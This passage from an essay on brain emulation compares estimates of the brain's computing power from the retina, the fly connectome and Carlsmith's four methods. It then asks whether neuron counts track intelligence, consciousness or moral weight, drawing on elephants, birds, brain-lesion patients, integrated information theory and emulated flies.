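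This is a sensible reason to distrust neuron counts, but volume has problems too. Much of the brain's volume is white matter, which probably does little computing of its own. Estimates of the retina's size also differ. Moravec described it as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures of 25 square centimetres in area and 0.4 cubic centimetres in volume. With Sarpeshkar's volume, the brain would be only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and most of the hundredfold gap between the two methods would disappear.

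Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but that fraction was a guess. Ordinary phones now run programs that beat every human player, so Deep Blue's speed reflects the demands of 1997 chess software more than the computing power of Kasparov's brain.

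### An untypical piece of brain

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the emulation roadmap, objected to Moravec's use of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power. He said the retina is highly optimised and fairly stereotyped, which could bias any estimate based on it. It also has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more.

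Sandberg preferred neuron counts to volume. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But at 1,000 MIPS per retina, his ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so Moravec's figure would be 10 to 100 times too large.

This was probably a slip, though Sandberg's next estimate did come out higher than Moravec's. Sandberg started from the cortex and divided it into about 100 million columns of 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 10¹⁴ links. Simulating them at 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike would take 10 billion MIPS. His retina and cortex estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

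Some of that difference may come from the spike rate. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, partly because the brain couldn't supply the energy for much more. At that rate, Sandberg's method gives 10 to 100 million MIPS, which is no higher than Moravec's estimate. However, Sandberg's figure of 100 spikes per second is reasonable if it means the combined rate of a whole column.

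In his reply, Moravec granted that the retina is atypical and wrote that he would use another structure if he knew of programs that matched its function. He couldn't tell whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

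Two decades later, specialists on the retina were fairly sympathetic to basing such estimates on it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister says the retina is no simpler than other circuits, with perhaps a hundred cell types and almost every known neurotransmitter. He would accept scaling up from it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain. He thinks the retina probably changes less with experience than other circuits do, since researchers have looked for sophisticated learning there, such as storing images, and found none.

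Stephen Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether a neuron in the cortex would take about as much computing to model as one in the retina, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). He thought scaling by volume might work. He considered the hardest difference to be that signals mostly flow one way through the retina but loop back between areas of the cortex. Loops could make the exact timing of spikes matter, but his own models blur activity over 10 milliseconds. He still expected modellers to be able to keep track of timing without simulating each cell's biophysics.

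The estimate also depends on which of the retina's functions must be reproduced. Moravec included only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses its output while the eyes jump. Carlsmith used two artificial networks trained to predict the firing of retinal cells to estimate the computing power needed for the whole retina. One gave 10¹³ operations per second and the other 10¹⁴, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

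Even these numbers depend on how many cells the network is assumed to predict. Baccus's network needs about 20 billion operations to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of those operations process the image, which all the cells share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion. That is about 9 million operations per cell, compared with 20 billion when the network predicts a single cell. Carlsmith used the lower figure but was unsure how many cells to assume.

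### From the fly to the brain

An estimate based on a fly's brain has the advantage of covering a whole brain. If each of the brain's 139,255 neurons is modelled as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that takes 5 operations per millisecond, the model needs about 0.7 billion operations per second. The table scales up this figure in the same three ways as Moravec's figure of 1 billion for the retina.

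| Multiply by | Multiplier from the retina | Operations per second for a human brain | Multiplier from the fly | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 860 | 0.9 trillion | about 600,000 | about 400 trillion |
| Synapses | 100,000–1 million | 100–1,000 trillion | 2–20 million | 1,400–14,000 trillion |
| Volume | 4,000–100,000 | 4–100 trillion | about 30 million | about 21,000 trillion |

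Depending on the measure used for scaling, estimates from the fly differ by a factor of about 50 and those from the retina by more than 1,000. Scaling by neurons gives the lowest estimate in both cases, but the highest comes from synapses for the retina and from volume for the fly. Choosing the measure that gave the highest estimate for one therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate for another.

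Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by volume, but he scaled that figure down to a housefly by number of neurons. He rated the housefly, with 100,000 neurons, at 100 MIPS. Scaling down by volume would have given about 3 MIPS for a fruit fly.

For a model like this one, the scaling factors are fairly easy to work out because the computer has to update every neuron and deliver every spike. In the fly, updating takes 0.7 billion operations per second. Delivering spikes takes another 50 million, if each synapse receives one spike per second and each delivery takes one operation. Updating grows with the number of neurons and delivery with the number of synapses, so a human brain would need about 430 trillion operations per second for updating and 100 to 1,000 trillion for delivery. The total is between 500 and 1,500 trillion, a threefold range instead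 of a 50-fold one.

Volume affects how much tissue a project has to scan, but it doesn't enter this calculation unless signals that spread through the fluid between cells matter. If they do, Sandberg and Bostrom note that the model may have to divide the brain into small cubes and track the chemicals in each. A human brain would need about 1.4 trillion cubes, each 10 micrometres wide.

### A sum over regions

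The fly calculation treats all human neurons alike. A better one is the sum over regions from earlier, with each neuron's cost split into updating the neuron and processing its incoming spikes:

*C* = Σ *n*ᵣ(*u*ᵣ + *s*ᵣ*f*ᵣ*k*ᵣ)

Here *n*ᵣ is the number of neurons in region *r*, and *u*ᵣ is the number of operations per second needed to update one of them. Each neuron has *s*ᵣ incoming synapses, each synapse receives *f*ᵣ spikes per second, and each spike takes *k*ᵣ operations to process.

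The table below gives estimates of computing power in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). They assume 16 billion neurons in the cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum and 1 billion elsewhere. They also assume 10,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex and elsewhere, an average of 26 in the cerebellum, and one spike per second at every synapse.

| Region | Simple neurons everywhere | Detailed neurons outside the cerebellum | The same, with extra detail in the rest of the brain |
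|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 0.24 | 32 | 32 |
| Cerebellum | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.015 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Total | 0.6 | about 34 | about 1,030 |

A simple neuron model takes 5,000 operations per second to update, plus one for each incoming spike. A detailed model takes 1 million operations per second, plus 100 per spike, which are the high ends of the ranges that Carlsmith finds plausible. The last column gives the estimate if neurons in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other small structures need models divided into many compartments, at a billion operations per second per neuron, though nobody has shown that they do.

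If the middle column were right, applying the cortex's computing power per neuron to all 86 billion neurons would give 172 petaFLOP/s, five times too much. Using the cerebellum's figure would give 0.43 petaFLOP/s, about 80 times too little. The small structures could be ignored under the middle column's figures, but not if each of their neurons needed much more computing power than a cortical neuron. If each needed 16 times as much, the small structures together would need as much as the whole cortex.

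The cerebellum's share of the computing depends heavily on when the program updates each neuron. In the first column, the share is more than half because the program updates every granule cell a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If the program computed only when a spike arrived, this share would fall to about 1%. Carlsmith reports that the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, which suggests that its share of the useful computation is also well below its share of the neurons.

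The same correction applies to a more detailed estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom. They calculate that a model with about one compartment per synapse would need 10¹⁵ compartments, based on 100 billion neurons with 10,000 compartments each. If each cerebellar neuron has 26 compartments instead, the total falls to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, roughly a sixth as many.

Estimates from other mammals need similar care. Applying the earlier figure for a mouse neuron, 0.3 to 4 million operations per second, to every human neuron would give 26 to 340 petaFLOP/s. If the figure applied only outside the cerebellum, and cerebellar neurons were simple enough to add little, the total would be about 5 to 70 petaFLOP/s.

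### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the fullest treatment of the question. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's signals, much like the sum above. The functional method takes the computing power a program needs to do the job of one brain region and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did.

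The limit method is based on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The communication method compares how fast signals move around in brains and in computers, and assumes that the two have a similar balance between communication and calculation.

| Method | Operations per second |
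|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from networks that predict retinal firing | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | up to 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Estimates of the brain's computing power based on the retina alone range from 10¹² to 10²⁰. Disagreement about how much computing the retina needs accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the choice of multiplier for scaling up to the whole brain accounts for the other factor of 1,000.

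Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones. He was unsure how the networks would scale to a whole retina, and they may use far more computing than the retina needs. He also listed ways the retina differs from the rest of the brain, including its narrow set of tasks, sparser connections and lower capacity for change. He noted that not all of these differences imply that other tissue needs more computing.

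Carlsmith based an estimate on the visual cortex, starting with an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations per second to classify ten images a second. For his middle estimate, he assumed that a program with fully human ability would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. But neurons in the visual cortex also respond to an animal's movements and to where it thinks it is, so nobody knows what share of their work the program reproduces.

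The limit method uses the energy of the whole brain, so regional differences don't affect it. However, it gives only an upper bound on computing power, and converting erased bits to arithmetic operations takes further argument.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second (1 petaFLOP/s) would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. He gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations per second.

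Carlsmith and Moravec both estimated the computing power needed for what the roadmap calls a simulation, not an emulation. Carlsmith asked how much computing would let a machine perform the same tasks as the brain, by whatever means. Moravec wrote that 1,000 instructions per second was probably too few to model an actual neuron, and that his figure was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

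Emulation is likely to need more computing power. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's figures run from 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Most of their workshop participants favoured levels of detail from spiking neurons to the chemistry inside cells, which would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. These estimates also depend on the region, because if an emulation needs chemistry only in the hypothalamus, leaving it out of the cortex reduces the computing power required.

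### What a wrong estimate costs

Plausible assumptions about specialisation change the total summed over regions by a factor of more than 1,000, from 0.6 to about 1,030 petaFLOP/s. Moravec's forecasts suggest that an error that large needn't ruin a research programme. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s his target was 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000, and he still expected it by about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. Prices may fall more slowly in future. If they halved only every three years, it would take about 20 years to make up for a hundredfold underestimate.

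Researchers who are short of computing power can also run the model slowly. On a machine that supplies 34 petaFLOP/s, a model that needs 1,030 petaFLOP/s to run in real time would take about 30 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The emulation would be the same, provided the machine had enough memory. A shortage of memory is harder to work around. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses of one large simulation, so he had to regenerate them at every time step.

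Specialisation is a bigger problem for the method, because extra computing power can't replace a missing rule. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point about artificial intelligence in the 1998 commentary, arguing that faster machines needn't speed up work in fields where researchers mainly lack knowledge. If modellers don't know how the peptide AGRP keeps a mouse hungry for hours, they can't find out by using a computer a thousand times faster, and will have to go back to experiments on living animals.

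## Whether neuron counts measure intelligence, consciousness or moral weight

People also use neuron counts to compare minds. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so by this reasoning an emulated mouse should be much more intelligent than an emulated fly, more likely to be conscious, or more important morally. The effect of the total is hard to isolate because most features of a brain grow together. The most useful cases are animals and patients for whom the total and the number in a particular region lead to different predictions.

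### Elephants, whales and crows

An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person but is not considered three times as intelligent. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but had a third as many neurons.

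Elephants have about 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical neuron, compared with about four in most other mammals studied. The extra cells may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* gives some support to the trunk explanation. African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum (by about 15%) than Asian elephants, which tend to wrap the trunk around objects.

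The table compares elephants with other animals. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and, in mammals, includes the cortex. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues published the whale count in 2014, and Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues gave the bird and monkey figures in a 2016 survey of 28 bird species.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Share in the cortex or pallium |
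|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 19% |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 billion | – |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 27% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 61% |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 55% |

Before they counted the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to a species' cognitive abilities. By that measure, elephants, with 256 billion, would rank above humans, with 85 billion. The researchers concluded that the cortical number matters instead. That change was reasonable, but the elephant data can't independently test the cortical hypothesis because the researchers chose it partly on the basis of those data.

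Whales are a better test of the cortical hypothesis, and they pose a problem for it. If Mortensen's count is right, a pilot whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as a person. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory expects whales to have fewer than humans, because whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals, whose large cortices have few neurons for their size. A direct count should normally outweigh an extrapolation from pigs and antelopes, though a huge, folded cortex is difficult to sample. Pilot whales are social and learn well, but there is little evidence that they outthink people. Defenders of the hypothesis could add that signals travel further in a whale's brain, or that whales have no hands with which to show their intelligence. Either may be true, but the hypothesis would then no longer be about neuron number alone.

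Evidence from birds supports the hypothesis better. A macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and a macaque's about 87, yet the macaw has slightly more pallial neurons because they are packed more tightly. Ranking the two species by pallial neuron count therefore puts them close together, which fits their behaviour much better than ranking them by brain mass. In 2022 Daniel Sol and colleagues found that bird species with more pallial neurons more often invent new ways of feeding.

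Neuron count still doesn't predict everything birds can do. In one test of self-control, an animal sees food inside a clear tube and has to go round to the open end instead of hitting the front. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens did this as well as chimpanzees, which have roughly six times as many cortical neurons. Since both species scored nearly perfectly, the test may have been too easy to separate them.

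Birds lack the six-layered neocortex of mammals. Their pallial neurons mostly form clusters, although Martin Stacho and colleagues found in 2020 that fibres in parts of the pigeon and owl forebrain cross in a pattern resembling cortical columns and layers. The region whose neuron count predicts intelligence must therefore be defined more broadly than "neocortex", perhaps as any large forebrain structure that combines information from the senses and learns.

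Within one species, neuron number seems to predict very little. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that men have on average 23 billion neurons in the neocortex and women 19 billion, but there is no matching difference in general intelligence. Across species, the number of cortical or pallial neurons is probably a fair first guess at intelligence for related animals, but a poor way to rank a whale against a person.

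### A missing cerebellum and a damaged brainstem

People can lack most of a normal brain's neurons and still be conscious. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital complaining of dizziness and nausea. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum, the part of the brain that normally contains most of its neurons. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked without help until she was seven, and her movements were still somewhat impaired, but she could evidently feel ill and describe her symptoms.

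Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate cases of people born without a cerebellum. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, finds that every well-studied person born without one had movement problems and some cognitive impairment, such as delayed language. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that the condition is rare and often fatal, and that most patients keep fragments of the cerebellum. Other regions may also take over some of its work when a brain develops without one. Adults who lose theirs are therefore better evidence. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, report that patients who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum to a stroke or injury become unsteady and slur their speech, but don't complain that their consciousness has faded.

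Damage to a tiny part of the brainstem can cause coma. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 patients whose brainstem lesions had caused coma with 24 whose lesions had not. The coma patients were much more likely to have damage in one small area of the upper pons, near a nucleus that helps keep the forebrain awake. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes an earlier comparison of coma patients that implicated a similar area. The entire brainstem contains only a small fraction of the roughly one billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum.

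Damage above the brainstem usually has to be extensive and affect both hemispheres to cause a coma, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 107 people who lost consciousness after cortical damage with 64 who did not. No single cortical site distinguished the two groups, but the normal relationship between activity in the damaged area and activity in the brainstem predicted loss of consciousness. This suggests that the two areas work as one network.

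These patients show that the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are not necessary for consciousness and that some much smaller groups are. But they don't show that the small groups produce experience. Damage to the area in the pons might end consciousness because the area contributes to experience itself, or only because the cortex needs it to stay awake.

### Why the cerebellum might not count

Tononi and Koch explain the cerebellum's small role with integrated information theory (IIT). The theory begins with features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified and being one specific experience among many possible ones. It then asks what a physical system would need to be like to have those features. Its central quantity is Φ, which in simplified form is

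Φ = min over *P* of *D*(*C*, *C*ₚ)

Here *C* describes how the system's present state constrains its own past and future. *P* is a way of dividing the system into parts, *C*ₚ is the same description after cutting the connections between those parts, and *D* measures the difference between the two descriptions. Φ is the difference made by the least damaging cut. The theory holds that a system with more Φ than any system that overlaps it is conscious, and that its Φ is the quantity of its experience.

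If a system's modules never affect each other, cutting between them changes nothing, so its integrated information (Φ) is zero however many modules it has. Φ is also zero if signals run strictly one way, because later stages never influence earlier ones. On Tononi and Koch's account, the cerebellum is close to a set of independent modules. Each handles its own inputs and outputs largely separately, whereas areas of the cortex constantly influence one another. Adding granule cells would therefore give an elephant finer control of its trunk without giving it more experience.

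Nobody can compute Φ for a cerebellum, because there are far too many possible cuts and states. Scott Aaronson also pointed out in 2014 that a very simple system, a grid of identical logic gates, would have more Φ than a human brain if it were large enough, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. So the number of parts can matter a great deal in IIT if they are connected in the right way. In 2025 a large experiment tested IIT against a rival theory, on which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely. The results conflicted with predictions of both theories.

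There is also some evidence that the cerebellum is involved in consciousness. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* reports that the amount of information about a stimulus in the cerebellum changed with the depth of sedation, though less simply than in the cortex. But the cerebellum receives much of its input from the cortex, so it would probably show a change like this even if it contributed nothing to experience.

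### Children born without most of their cortex

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that consciousness requires a particular arrangement of circuits but no minimum brain size. He locates this arrangement in the upper brainstem and the structures just above it, where he thinks the brain combines information about the animal's surroundings, its needs and its possible next actions. A key part is the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, which turns the eyes and head towards a target. The cortex makes the contents of experience much richer, but in his view experience can occur without it.

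Merker took the idea from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who reported on 750 operations for epilepsy in 1954. They operated under local anaesthetic, so they could talk to patients while removing large pieces of cortex. None of the removals interrupted consciousness. Electrical stimulation of the cortex accidentally set off many kinds of seizure, but never the complete pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on. They suspected that absence seizures start in a central system below the cortex.

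Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, in which the cerebral hemispheres are completely or almost completely absent and a sac of fluid takes their place (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014, *Hydranencephaly*). The midbrain is usually spared. Merker joined an online group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families in 2004. He saw children smile and laugh, fuss when something upset them, respond differently to familiar people, and prefer certain toys or tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise and seemed pleased with the result. A 1999 study by Alan Shewmon and colleagues had judged four such children conscious by the usual standards of a neurological examination.

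Many of these children keep some cortex, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the remaining cortex doesn't match their abilities. It often includes visual cortex and rarely includes auditory cortex, yet the children usually hear better than they see. He also cites the neurologist Eduard Gamper's 1926 description of a girl who smiled despite having no brain tissue above the thalamus.

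Researchers disagree mostly about what such behaviour proves. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but thinks that experience requires the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that Merker's definition leaves out self-reflection, which none of the children's behaviour seems to need. That objection has little bearing on whether a child can feel pain, since pain doesn't require self-reflection.

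Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, compare the effects of losing each structure. Rodents and monkeys that lose the superior colliculus can still see fairly well, whereas people who lose the primary visual cortex go blind. Because the animals still had a cortex, the result shows that the colliculus isn't necessary for sight, but it doesn't rule out that the colliculus could support experience alone. Blindsight is harder for Merker to explain. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they insist they can't see. Subcortical structures can evidently guide sensible behaviour without any experience the person can report, and the same might be true of the children's responses.

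A post titled *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests checking whether children without a cerebral cortex have different phases of sleep, like the dreaming and non-dreaming sleep of other people. This probably wouldn't settle whether they are conscious, because the pons controls the outward signs of dreaming sleep and can produce them without a cortex. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) still defends the idea of subcortical consciousness. It bases this consciousness on systems in the upper brainstem that maintain wakefulness and make experiences feel good or bad, and suggests that a simple kind of feeling could begin in the last three months of pregnancy.

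Neither Merker nor his critics think the total number of neurons decides whether someone has experiences. Merker's view implies that well under a billion human neurons are enough for some experience. His critics' view implies that even tens of billions are not enough without a working cortex, since most children with hydranencephaly have a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons.

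### Neurons as moral weights

Some people use neuron number as a rough way to weigh the welfare of different species against each other. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this heuristic in a draft of *What We Owe the Future*, and the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears suggested it as a way to include animals in cost-benefit analysis. They want a measurable proxy for an animal's capacity for good and bad experiences, much as economists use income to estimate human welfare, and they don't claim that neurons matter in themselves.

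In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver gives an example of weighting welfare by neuron count. A person has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so one unit of chicken welfare counts for 0.002564 of a human unit. Suppose one policy raises the welfare of 10 people by 2 units each, and another raises the welfare of 5,000 chickens by 2 units each. The people gain 20 units. Shriver puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 human units and concludes that the people should come first, but 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 is 25.64, so these weights favour the chickens. The two policies would be equally good at 3,900 chickens.

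Adam Shriver wrote that report for the research group Rethink Priorities, which summarised it in 2022 in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*. The report considers several reasons why more neurons might mean more moral weight.

One argument is that more neurons bring more intelligence, and more intelligence brings more moral weight. Elephants and whales already make the first link doubtful. The second is doubtful too, because few people think a clever adult's toothache matters more than a child's. Intelligence could even reduce suffering, since someone who knows a pain will soon end may find it easier to bear.

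Studies of people don't show that extra neurons produce more feeling, which is another possible reason for tying moral weight to neuron count. Greater sensitivity to pain sometimes goes with thicker cortex, while chronic pain often goes with a loss of volume in related areas. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to detect physical pain from brain scans, and it relied on reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others.

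Shriver also imagines taking a network of eight neurons and replacing one direct connection with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always fires when the one before it fires. The network now has 62.5% more neurons and does exactly what it did before, so it would be odd if its experiences had become 62.5% more important. The example shows that any contribution extra neurons make has to come from what they do. It doesn't show that extra neurons in real animals do nothing, because real brains tend to prune useless neurons.

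A third argument is that some welfare-related abilities need a minimum number of neurons. This is surely true, but the minimum may be low. Bees have fewer than a million neurons, yet they can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and they appear to play. If these abilities are what matter, researchers would do better to test for them directly.

Shriver still thinks that weighting by neuron number is better than giving animals no weight, which is the usual practice in economics, and would include it as one measure among several. He worries that, used alone, it favours humans. It does favour humans over chickens and pigs, but not over very small animals that are numerous enough. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil holds about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematode worms. At around 300 neurons each, these worms would have nearly 200 times as many neurons as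 all living people. Weighting by neuron number alone would therefore put their total welfare far above that of humans, unless it were first established on other grounds that they feel nothing.

In 2023 Bob Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities published estimates of how widely each species' welfare can vary, based on several models, one of which used neuron counts. Their middle estimate for a chicken was about a third of the human range, with plausible values from 0.002 to 0.87. That middle estimate is about 130 times the figure from neuron count alone, 0.0026, which is near the bottom of the plausible range.

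An average over uncertain moral weights depends on which species is the unit. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% chance that a chicken has 1/390 of a human's moral weight, the neuron-count figure, and a 10% chance that it has a third. The average is about 1/28. Measured in chickens, however, a human is worth 390 with 90% probability and 3 with 10%, which averages about 351, so a chicken is worth 1/351 of a human. The two answers differ more than tenfold. Critics of neuron counts sometimes argue that even a small chance of a higher figure should dominate, but this argument is inconclusive without a reason to hold one species' value fixed.

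Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the moral status of digital minds, gives a better argument for counting neurons. He expects that if many small minds merged into one large one, the large mind would matter roughly as much as all of them together. This is plausible if the parts keep doing what they did before. The argument applies much less to an elephant's cerebellum, which may never have been made of parts that felt anything. Anyone who accepts Shulman's reasoning still has to decide which neurons to count, because an elephant would matter as much as three people by total neurons but only a third as much as one person by cortical neurons.

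### An emulated fly or mouse

Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, calls his company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" in M2now's *Flies In The Machine*. He says nobody knows what it experiences, but Eon takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and wants to give it a rich environment. His view assumes that a living fly may feel something and that the model copies enough of the fly for the feeling to carry over. It does not depend on size, since he thinks care for such beings should start "at the smallest scale".

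Mineault wrote in September 2026 that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", after people online began to worry that others were torturing them. His reasons are mostly technical and don't depend on the number of neurons. A connectome leaves out some information about the brain, and most of the demonstrations have no loop from sensation to movement. These are good reasons to deny that anybody has uploaded a fly, but weaker reasons to deny that the models have any experience, because a model could be unlike a fly and still feel something, though there is no particular evidence that any does. The reasons would also no longer apply to better models.

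Researchers separately dispute whether a living fly feels anything. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended Merker's theory to insects in 2016. According to *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, they argue that a region called the central complex does for an insect what the superior colliculus does for a vertebrate, which is to model the animal as it moves through its surroundings. Key and colleagues disagree because they think that feeling pain requires circuits that monitor and predict the brain's own processing of a stimulus, and they find no such circuits in the fly. They add that their model could be wrong and that they haven't proved insects feel nothing.

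The table applies these views to accurate emulations, though only Tononi and Koch discuss emulation themselves. The next two rows depend on the assumption that an accurate emulation would feel whatever the animal feels.

| View | What matters | Emulated fly | Emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tononi and Koch | The physical causes inside the computer | Next to no experience | Next to no experience |
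| Merker, with Barron and Klein | Circuits that join senses, needs and actions | Probably some experience | Probably some experience |
| Key and colleagues | Circuits that monitor the brain's own processing | No felt pain | Felt pain possible |
| Weighting by neuron number | The total | 1/600,000 of a person | 1/1,200 of a person |

Eon's current fly is far from accurate, even by the standard most favourable to it. Its brain model includes the wiring of the central complex, but it has no hunger or other internal needs, so Merker's three-way combination can't take place. It also can't form memories. A richer environment would change which of its neurons fire, but it is hard to see how that could make the model better off.

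Neuron number is an especially unreliable measure for software. A programmer could replace Shriver's chain of five neurons with a short delay, which would lower the count without changing the behaviour. Existing human-scale models have 86 billion simulated neurons, so by a strict count they would have the moral weight of a person, even though their brainstems are little more than a sparser version of their cortex.

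If there were independent reasons to think that an emulation feels something, its neuron count might help to compare it with others. The total would then have to include every copy. About 600,000 copies of an emulated fly, or 1,200 of an emulated mouse, would equal one person by this measure, and a company with enough computers could run that many within hours.

Which regions a team builds first may matter more than the neuron count. A team might well begin with a mouse's cortex, where the best maps and recordings are, and add the hypothalamus and brainstem last. Merker's view implies that adding them could turn a model that feels nothing into one that feels hunger and fear, whereas on Coenen's view it would wake a cortex that already had what experience requires.
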